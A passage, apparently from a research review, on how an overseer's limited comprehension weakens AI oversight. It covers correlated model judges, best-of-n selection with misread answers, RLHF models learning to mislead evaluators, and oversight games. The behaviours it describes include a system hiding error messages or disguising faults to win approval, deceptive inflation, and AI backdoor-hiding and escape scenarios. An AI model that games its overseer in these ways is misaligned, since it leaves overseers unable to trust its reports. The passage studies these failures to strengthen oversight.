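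Majority voting is a bad rule for overseers who tend to approve. If two flags out of 11 were enough to reject an item, this weak panel would detect 65% of the faults, with a false-alarm rate of 26%.

All these figures assume that overseers make their mistakes independently. If all 11 always make the same mistakes, the majority is right as often as each of them is, at 60%, 55% or 45%. Majority voting then no longer helps when individual accuracy is above 50% or hurts when it is below, and the curve is again a straight line.

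Real model judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers' families whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

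*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges can't raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, as long as the average correlation stays the same.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of items the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

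Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people rejected. This probably makes the judges look more alike than they would on questions with a clear answer, such as a drug dose. But judges weak in a language may have learned it from mostly the same few texts, and would then tend to misunderstand the same words.

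### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one that the overseer scores highest. Suppose that true quality and the overseer's score both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of *ρ*. An answer with a score of *s* then has an average quality of *ρs*, so

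expected gain in quality = *ρ* × *M*_*n*

where *M*_*n* is the expected highest value among *n* draws from the distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 answers, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), it never exceeds √(2 ln *n*), so it grows very slowly.

For any *n*, the gain falls linearly as the correlation falls. With 100 answers, it is 2.3 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9, 1.5 at 0.6 and 0.75 at 0.3. A weak overseer still helps, but more answers are a poor substitute for a better overseer. An overseer with a correlation of 0.7 gains more from 10 answers (1.08) than one with a correlation of 0.3 gains from 1,000 (0.97).

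The result is very different if the overseer occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Suppose it scores most answers perfectly but misreads a few and gives them extremely high scores unrelated to their quality. If it misreads any of the *n* answers, a misread answer wins, and on average that answer is no better than a random one. The gain is therefore *M*_*n* times the chance that the overseer misreads none of them. This chance is *c*^*n*, where *c* is the share of answers it reads correctly, so the formula for the ten-part answer applies again.

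| Share of answers misread | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.1% | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An overseer that misreads 1% of answers looks excellent on any ordinary test, but while it is useful for choosing among 10 answers, it is worthless for choosing among 1,000. Raising the misreading rate from 0.1% to 5% removes almost all of the gain from choosing among 100 answers, but less than half of the gain from choosing among 10.

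*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error and examines the average quality of answers that score above a very high threshold. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors become rare only slowly, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

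*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-*n* selection when quality has an upper limit. With independent normal errors in the score, the chosen answer keeps improving as *n* grows. With errors whose tail falls off exponentially, the improvement levels off. With heavier tails, quality eventually returns to the average. In this last case, a higher correlation between score and quality only postpones the decline to a larger *n*. An overseer's correlation with the truth, the figure most tests report, therefore can't show whether its usefulness will collapse.

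Normal errors can also cause trouble if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then increasingly belong to bad answers, and Gui and colleagues show that the result can be worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates the number of answers at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one:

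*n** = exp((*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²))

Here *μ*_c and *μ*_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and *σ*_c and *σ*_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1.5 points apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, this happens at about 90 answers. If the overseer understands less and the averages are 1 point apart, it happens at about 7. Because the gap between the averages is squared inside an exponential, shrinking it by a third reduces the safe number of answers by more than 90%.

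It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors, though the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data and found that failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of moderately heavy tails, best-of-*n* scores can grow only slowly with *n*, and concludes that the method avoids the most severe form of the problem. Slow growth in scores doesn't guarantee that the winning answers are good.

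One of Gui and colleagues' experiments comes close to varying comprehension directly. They had reward models choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, sometimes without giving them the problem. When a reward model called Tulu was given the problem, its accuracy peaked at 64 answers and did not clearly decline after that. When it was given only the answers, its accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. But the decline almost disappeared when the researchers masked the problem and kept the usual format, so the unfamiliar format probably lowered accuracy more than the missing information did.

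An overseer that gives a middling score to whatever it doesn't understand will rarely cause a collapse of this kind, because the answers it misreads seldom get the top score. One that praises what it doesn't understand is much more dangerous, as when the model judge Prometheus 2 gave a mismatched test item full marks in Amharic. Kwa and colleagues note that a limit on scores prevents the catastrophic case. If an overseer correctly gives 5 out of 5 to ten of 100 answers and also gives a 5 to one it has misread, a random choice among the top scores picks the misread answer one time in eleven. With no upper limit, the misread answer could score higher than the other ten and be picked every time.

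## When the system being judged is more capable than the overseer

In the examples so far, the faults did not depend on who was checking. A model gave a wrong dose because it was mistaken about the dose, and the reviewer could read that sentence or not by chance. This changes when developers train a system on an overseer's verdicts or use them to choose among its outputs. The system then loses reward only for the faults the overseer notices, so those faults become rarer.

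A system that knows more than its overseer has more ways to win approval without being right. But the gap in capability doesn't determine whether the overseer understands a given answer. A nurse may fully understand a one-line dosing instruction from a model that knows far more medicine than she does, while a pharmacology professor with weak Swahili may be unable to follow an answer in Swahili from a model that knows much less than he does.

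### Which faults survive training

Suppose a system gives 100 faulty answers and the overseer can recognise a share *c* of the faults. Training then gets rid of 90% of the faults she can recognise and leaves the others alone. If it does so by correcting the answers, her detection rate for the remaining faults is

detection rate = 0.1*c* / (1 − 0.9*c*)

If the system instead swaps each recognisable fault for one she can't see, the rate is only 0.1*c*.

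| Faults she can recognise | Detected before training | Detected after, faults corrected | Detected after, faults disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 66% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 29% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 6% | 4% |

Before training, the share of faults an overseer detects rises in a straight line with how much the overseer understands, so one who can recognise 80% of the faults instead of 95% detects 15 points fewer. After training that corrects faults, the same difference in understanding lowers detection of the remaining faults by 37 points. The curve is now steepest among overseers who understand nearly everything.

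The detection rate can be low after training even if no more faults get past the overseer than before. At *c* = 0.8, if training corrects the faults, 28 are left and 20 get past her, as many as before. If it disguises them, 92 get past her. She approves 92 of the 100 answers in both cases, so the developer can't tell from her approval rate which has happened.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what training rewards when a person sees only part of what a system does. They compare the true value of what happened, *G*, with the value the person expects given what she observed, *G*_obs. Training on her preferences favours a high average *G*_obs. She overestimates the system by max(0, *G*_obs − *G*) and underestimates it by max(0, *G* − *G*_obs).

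One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If she sees the error, she rates the result −5. If she sees no message and thinks failure and inaction are equally likely, she rates it −2.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's rating by 2.5 points without fixing the installation.

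Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the overseer sees, a system that maximises *G*_obs but falls short of the best true result must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system leads the overseer to overestimate its results more than she would the best system's. In overjustification, it accepts a worse true result so that she underestimates its results less than she would the best system's. An assistant that clutters its output with long logs to look diligent is overjustifying. An overseer who approves by default encourages a system to hide problems, while one who distrusts whatever she can't follow probably encourages it to make a show of its work. The problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, but the researchers call this unrealistic.

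### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model on people's judgements and then training a language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues did this with two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. The program-writing model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people checked each program with about two simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

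| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The detection rates therefore fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly changed. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, whereas they would have misjudged half by guessing at random between the two options.

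The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, which made their faults harder to see. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. Training can therefore reduce how much the overseer understands, as well as exploit what she already fails to understand.

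These figures are old, and some are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the reward models for the question task never saw the text the questions were about. The model in training saw a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they fixed both problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

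The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the same critique, that they withheld the text to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. Many overseers do lack the time, but that doesn't justify cutting the text for the model being trained.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. When they put both problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They restored the two problems together, so we can't tell how much the reward model's ignorance mattered. A model that can't read the story won't learn the answers, however well its overseer understands them. The result for programs is better supported, although the setup cut off some of the programming problems and limited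 the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

### Which gaps a system can learn

Faults can gather in an overseer's blind spots only if the overseer's errors follow a pattern the system can learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes systematic errors in feedback as the ones models have an incentive to fit. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to test how far a judge's errors spread. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know", with rewards from various graders.

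When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The researchers also built a grader that approved wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no pattern. After training, this grader approved 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance.

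The effect spread much further when a judge rejected nearly all the answers to one type of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions outside its training set, the trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. The researchers also took a grader about as lenient as the answer key and set its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. Refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected.

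Training also made the difference between topics nearly all-or-nothing. Another judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they made the same mistakes.

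These are false alarms, and the experiment covered only short answers. But the judges' preferences about the form of answers spread too. A grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A reviewer with weak Swahili misses the same words and constructions every time, so her errors are more systematic than random, and a system trained on her verdicts could probably learn them.

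Weak judges often seem to approve wrong answers when rewarding stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models, task and format.

### Engels and colleagues' oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success at oversight depends on the capabilities of both sides. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. Each model got one score as a Guard, *E*_G, and another as a Houdini, *E*_H, on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

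*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800. As its score falls steadily, its win rate therefore follows an S-curve, even if nothing else about the game has a threshold.

The researchers then related a model's score in a game, *E*, to its general capability, *g*. For *g* they used its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Their function is a broken line with two bends:

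*E* = *E*_1 if *g* ≤ *g*_1

*E* = *E*_1 + *α*(*g* − *g*_1) if *g*_1 < *g* < *g*_2

*E* = *E*_2 if *g* ≥ *g*_2

Below *g*_1, a model is too weak to play properly and its score stays at *E*_1. Above *g*_2, it has mastered the game and its score stays at *E*_2. In between, each point of general capability adds *α* points of skill, so *α* = (*E*_2 − *E*_1)/(*g*_2 − *g*_1).

On the lower plateau, a weaker Guard would do no worse, but oversight has not necessarily collapsed. For example, if *E*_1 is 800 and the opponent scores 1,000, even the weakest Guard wins 24% of its games.

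All three phases appeared in a toy game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can force a win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. The models wrote programs to play the game. Scores were flat among the weakest models, rose with capability, and levelled off among models that had found the perfect strategy, although some weak models didn't fit the pattern.

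For the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose between the full function and simpler versions. They mostly fitted straight or flat lines.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy through discussion and votes. Both sides improved with capability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two models arguing for opposite answers. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not.
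- In Backdoor Code, one model tries to hide a harmful change in a program and another inspects it. The hiding side improved steeply, the inspectors hardly at all. Stronger models were better at making a change that worked, but no better at concealing one.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome. The monitors improved with capability, while the escaping side stayed about the same.

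### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a Guard could oversee a system 400 points more capable. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Using more steps narrows the capability gap at each step but adds more chances to fail. Suppose each point of general capability adds one point of skill for both Guards and Houdinis. If the two are evenly matched at equal capability, oversight across a 400-point capability gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two, so one step is better. If Guards instead have a 400-point skill advantage at equal capability, the success rate across the same gap is 50% in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three, so two steps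 are best.

With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates are:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random wins 50% of the time, while random players in the other games almost never win. At this gap, a Debate judge's verdicts would carry very little information.

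None of these rates comes from an observed match. The 14 models' leaderboard scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The estimates assume that the lines continue without a plateau, even though the researchers' own function has two plateaus.

### Why general capability is not comprehension

The results transfer poorly to partial comprehension, mainly because the horizontal axis is a leaderboard score, which combines knowledge, reasoning, style and other qualities. A high-scoring model may understand a Yoruba text less well than a low-scoring model understands a simple English one. Engels and colleagues compared different judges. A study of comprehension could instead have the same judge read one debate in both English and Yoruba, which would change how much it understood while its general capability stayed the same.

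Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise a related objection to the Debate result. The questions stayed equally difficult while the judges improved, so better judges may have known the answers or read better, without being any better at evaluating arguments. Better reading would still be a relevant finding for a study of comprehension, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of already knowing the answers.

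The plateaus are also weak evidence of thresholds in comprehension. The researchers assumed the three phases and then fitted them to the data, and the clearest example is a counting game with a perfect strategy. The models are from 2023 to early 2025, so the fitted slopes may not describe current models. There is still reason to expect plateaus, because an overseer who can't read any of the relevant sentences does no worse by understanding even less of the others, and one who already catches every fault can't improve.

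### When more research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People may also use what they learn about an answer to confirm it. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. Participants could question a language model they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model's answers were 75% correct, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

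In a second study, 106 people saw a model's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They still got only 73% to 74% right, and the model was again right 75% of the time. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answers on average, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the group offered $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, and each one a reader verifies can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. Even an unbiased reader might gain some confidence from these checks, so the rise in confidence alone doesn't prove bias. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research had some value.

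Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer from the model and also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, though the group was too small to show that hiding the answer helps. An overseer may do better to look up a dose before reading the model's answer, because she then has a figure to compare it with. If she looks it up afterwards, she may end up looking for agreement.

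### The assumption that accuracy always rises

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, base their theory on the assumption that accuracy increases with capability. They also assume that a weak judge choosing between a right and a wrong answer from two stronger models picks the right one half the time at zero capability, and that this share never falls as capability rises.

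Applying this to comprehension would first require a measure of it that ranks overseers in the same order on every kind of item. Even capability doesn't seem to rank them consistently here. Without help, GPT-4o mini beat Gemma 3 4B on one set of expert questions (18.3% to 14.4%) but lost on another (11.4% to 20.5%). In comparing protocols, Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges' capability separately in each set, by their unaided accuracy. If comprehension were also measured by the accuracy of verdicts, the claim that accuracy rises with comprehension would be true by definition. A separate reading test would avoid this problem.

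Other influences would also have to stay fixed, including subject knowledge, time and willingness to approve. The mix of faults would have to stay fixed too, because a system trained against a better reader may produce faults that are harder to find.

Most importantly, understanding a little more must never make a wrong answer more convincing. This condition could easily fail. A reader who follows a persuasive false argument but not the technical reply to it will choose wrongly more often than a reader who understands neither and can only guess.

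Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens. When two models debated and exactly one was right, the weak judges' accuracy was below 50% in 7 of 12 conditions, and as low as 32.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some judges may have chosen a third option. Unless that explains the low accuracy, the judges did worse than Jiang and colleagues assume a judge with no capability would. If comprehension works the same way, the curve could dip below *Q* = 0 before it rises, and a reviewer who knows a little Swahili could be a worse check on a persuasive system than one who knows none.

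## What can stand in for missing comprehension

Explaining one unfamiliar slang term helped model judges with a short request, but a glossary is little use to a reviewer who can't read most of an answer. An organisation with no reviewer who knows both Swahili and medicine needs a substitute, such as a translator, an answer key or a panel of other judges.

### Translating before judging

Burkert and colleagues tested round-trip translation from English into 29 other languages and back. The judges, three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, saw only the original English sentence and the English that came back, and graded from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. Three professional linguists graded 300 of these round trips from the same English texts.

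| Languages | Examples | Correlation between judges and linguists | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | German, Arabic | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Middle | Czech, Tamil | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Low-resource | Tigrinya, Dzongkha | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.86 |

Agreement hardly varied between languages, but the quality of the round-trip translations varied a great deal. On the harder half of the sentences, the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. The judge no longer needed to understand Fijian, but the translators did, and they mostly didn't understand it well enough.

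An overseer who can't read Swahili would have an answer translated into English and judge the translation. Any translation error then changes what she judges. A translation model trained on thousands of medical texts may replace a wrong dose with the standard one, which hides the original error from her, or it may introduce an error into a correct dose.

Some errors disappear in translation. One of Burkert and colleagues' Finnish sentences has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but the English translation is "We were supposed to go to Thailand" with either ending. Translation also loses details, and the models had the most trouble preserving who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". In a round trip, mistakes in the two directions can also cancel out, so a perfect match doesn't prove that the Fijian translation was right.

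Suppose a share *t* of faulty answers are still faulty after translation, and a share *i* of sound answers have become faulty. If a judge has an oversight quality of *Q* in English and catches old and new faults equally well, its quality when working from translations is

(*t* − *i*) × *Q*

With *Q* = 0.8, *t* = 0.8 and *i* = 0.15, this is 0.52. A judge that can reach more than 0.52 by reading the Swahili directly does better without the translation.

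Mehrabi and colleagues compared the two approaches on their African translations. The table shows how well each judge's scores correlated with human ratings when the instructions were in English.

| Judge | Judged directly | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.24 |

All four judges did worse when they translated first. Only the prompt changed, so each judge presumably made its own translation and would have mistranslated the same words it misread. The judges also had to consider fluency, and a translation doesn't show how fluent the original was. Translating first also had the lowest average across three datasets, but this is weak evidence because the texts in the other two were already in English.

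In Bandarkar and colleagues' reading tests, by contrast, translating everything into English raised Llama-2-Chat's scores by 13 points. Separate software did the translating, and it handled the languages better than the model did. Translation should help when the translator understands more than the judge, but a judge that reads Swahili nearly as well as English has little to gain from it.

### Comparing with a reference answer

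A judge that has the correct answer only needs to compare other answers with it, which usually takes less comprehension than solving the problem. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how accurately judges given the correct answers marked responses to translated exam questions. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, was right 97.4% of the time in English, 97.3% in Arabic and 96.8% in French. A much smaller model trained to mark using only English examples scored 97.1%, 97.2% and 96.2%. Even a program that only searched for a text pattern was right 88% to 90% of the time.

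Comparing answers with a reference works unusually well for exam questions, because a short answer either matches or doesn't. But a ten-sentence medical answer can match the reference on the drug and the dose and still include a dangerous statement about something the reference doesn't cover.

The reference must also come from someone who understands the question. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, and the judge accepts exactly those answers that match it. When the reference is wrong, the judge rejects every correct answer. It accepts a wrong answer with probability *m*, the chance that the answer repeats the reference's mistake. Then

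*Q* = *r* − (1 − *r*) × *m*

*Q* is 0.9 if 90% of references are right and mistakes never coincide, but 0.4 if only 60% are right and half the mistakes coincide. When one model writes both the references and the answers, *m* moves towards 1, and the judge approves the model's most consistent mistakes. This is roughly what happened when Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own wrong answers as references.

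The main benefit of a reference is that an expert has to understand each question only once, and a judge can then mark thousands of answers to it. This works for a benchmark or a training set, but not when a nurse asks an assistant a new question, because nobody has written a reference for it yet.

Access to the source document can sometimes make up for missing comprehension, because the source contains the evidence, though not the verdict. Kumar and colleagues found that a frontier judge without the source scored 0.119 lower in balanced accuracy (about 0.24 in *Q*) than a mid-tier judge with it. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the source caught 93% of the errors, but only because it flagged most sentences. There, the source helped mainly by keeping the judge from flagging correct sentences.

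### Training the judge

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges on 100,000 graded answers in English and on their machine translations into Spanish and Basque. They tested the judges on two sets of answers. GPT-4o wrote the first set to deserve particular scores, much as in the training examples. People graded the second set, which was unlike the training examples.

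One of the models was Latxa, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to use Basque. The table shows how closely its scores correlated with the reference scores before and after it was trained to grade in all three languages.

| Test set and language | 8 billion parameters, before | After | 70 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, English | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
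| Familiar, Basque | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Unfamiliar, English | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Unfamiliar, Basque | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Training helped the small judge on both sets, but it helped the large judge only on the familiar one. On the unfamiliar set, the large judge got worse even in English, so poor knowledge of Basque can't be the reason. With each round of training, the large judge gave more answers the top score of 5. It got slightly better at judging conciseness and readability, but notably worse at judging logic and factual accuracy. An organisation that tested the large judge only on familiar material would have thought it had improved.

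The small judge's gain in Basque is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for its score on the familiar set before training, 0.46 and 0.745. If the second is right, training raised the score only from 0.745 to 0.805.

The judges seem to have learned more about grading than about a language from the examples. On Spanish answers, judges trained only on Basque examples averaged 0.757, compared with 0.771 for judges trained on Spanish and 0.468 for untrained judges. For Basque answers, starting with a model already proficient in Basque worked better than training an ordinary model on Basque examples. Latxa scored 0.760 after training on English examples, while an ordinary Llama model trained on Basque ones scored 0.717.

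*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers.

| Base model | English, before | After | 23 other languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.0% | 89.7% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.6% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
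| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 70.9% | 88.7% | 68.5% | 87.1% |

Training improved the judges in other languages, but most of them improved almost as much in English, so most of the gain probably came from better judging in general. Only Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, clearly narrowed the gap between English and the other languages. Training can also make a judge worse in a single language, as when Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on Indonesian answers fell from 70.0% to 68.1%.

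How Anugraha and colleagues chose their examples also limited what the judges could learn about a language. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the sample judgements, and the researchers kept only the items it judged correctly both in English and in the language of the text. This kept bad examples out but also removed the items the larger model had misunderstood.

Both groups got the best results with English instructions, even for texts in other languages. In Zubiaga and colleagues' tests, the reference answers apparently stayed in English too, which may explain part of the benefit. Anugraha and colleagues' judges were also most accurate when they reasoned in English, but training improved their reasoning in other languages. Native speakers rated its factual correctness at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for an untrained model. This improvement matters because a human reviewer who reads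 no English can check a judge's reasons only if they are in a language she can read.

### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ from one judge to the next. In Burkert and colleagues' English comparisons, where every judge could read the texts, one judge's grades correlated with one linguist's at about 0.65. The average of the three judges correlated with the average of the three linguists at 0.78.

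Judges that can't read a text well often fail on the same parts of it, and voting then adds little. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were worth about two independent votes. Burkert and colleagues' grammar test suggests that models from different companies share such gaps. For each language, linguists looked for sentences that fooled at least two of five models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. This selection meant those five were bound to do badly on the final test, but the lowest score, −0.34, well below chance, went to a Qwen model from Alibaba that wasn't used in the selection. On these sentences, adding Qwen's vote to a panel of the others would have made their mistakes look more certain.

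### Debate about a text the judge has not read

In a debate, the judge may not have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out.

In the first experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people who had not read the full text one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Adding a round of counter-arguments did not improve accuracy either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

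Longer debates worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations marked as genuine, but never the whole story. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage.

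It did in an experiment published a few months later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, with models as debaters.

| Judges | Question only | One adviser | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

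With two possible answers, *Q* is twice the accuracy minus 1, so debate raised *Q* from 0.20 to 0.76 for people who had read only the quotations from the story. They also had a good idea of when they might be wrong. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

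Khan and colleagues note that all of this depends on the quotations. Software checked them against the story, and without that check a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different plot. A verified Swahili quotation would be much less useful to a reviewer with weak Swahili. She would know the words were in the text, but the debaters could still disagree about what they meant.

Debate seems to help less when nothing is hidden and the judge doesn't know the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Initial accuracy was low partly because about half of the participants started with a false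 belief about the subject. With roughly 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. With a weighted vote after the debate, people's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No form of voting or discussion significantly helped panels of models, even as the panels grew. When similar models discussed a debate, those in the minority often gave up right answers, and did so more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels, which is a good reason to mix judges when several are available.

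A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. A single critique worked about as well as several rounds. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer cut the judges' approvals of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings, and hardly changed their rejections of right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of checking it. A critique can direct a judge to the faulty sentence, but the judge still has to understand that sentence.

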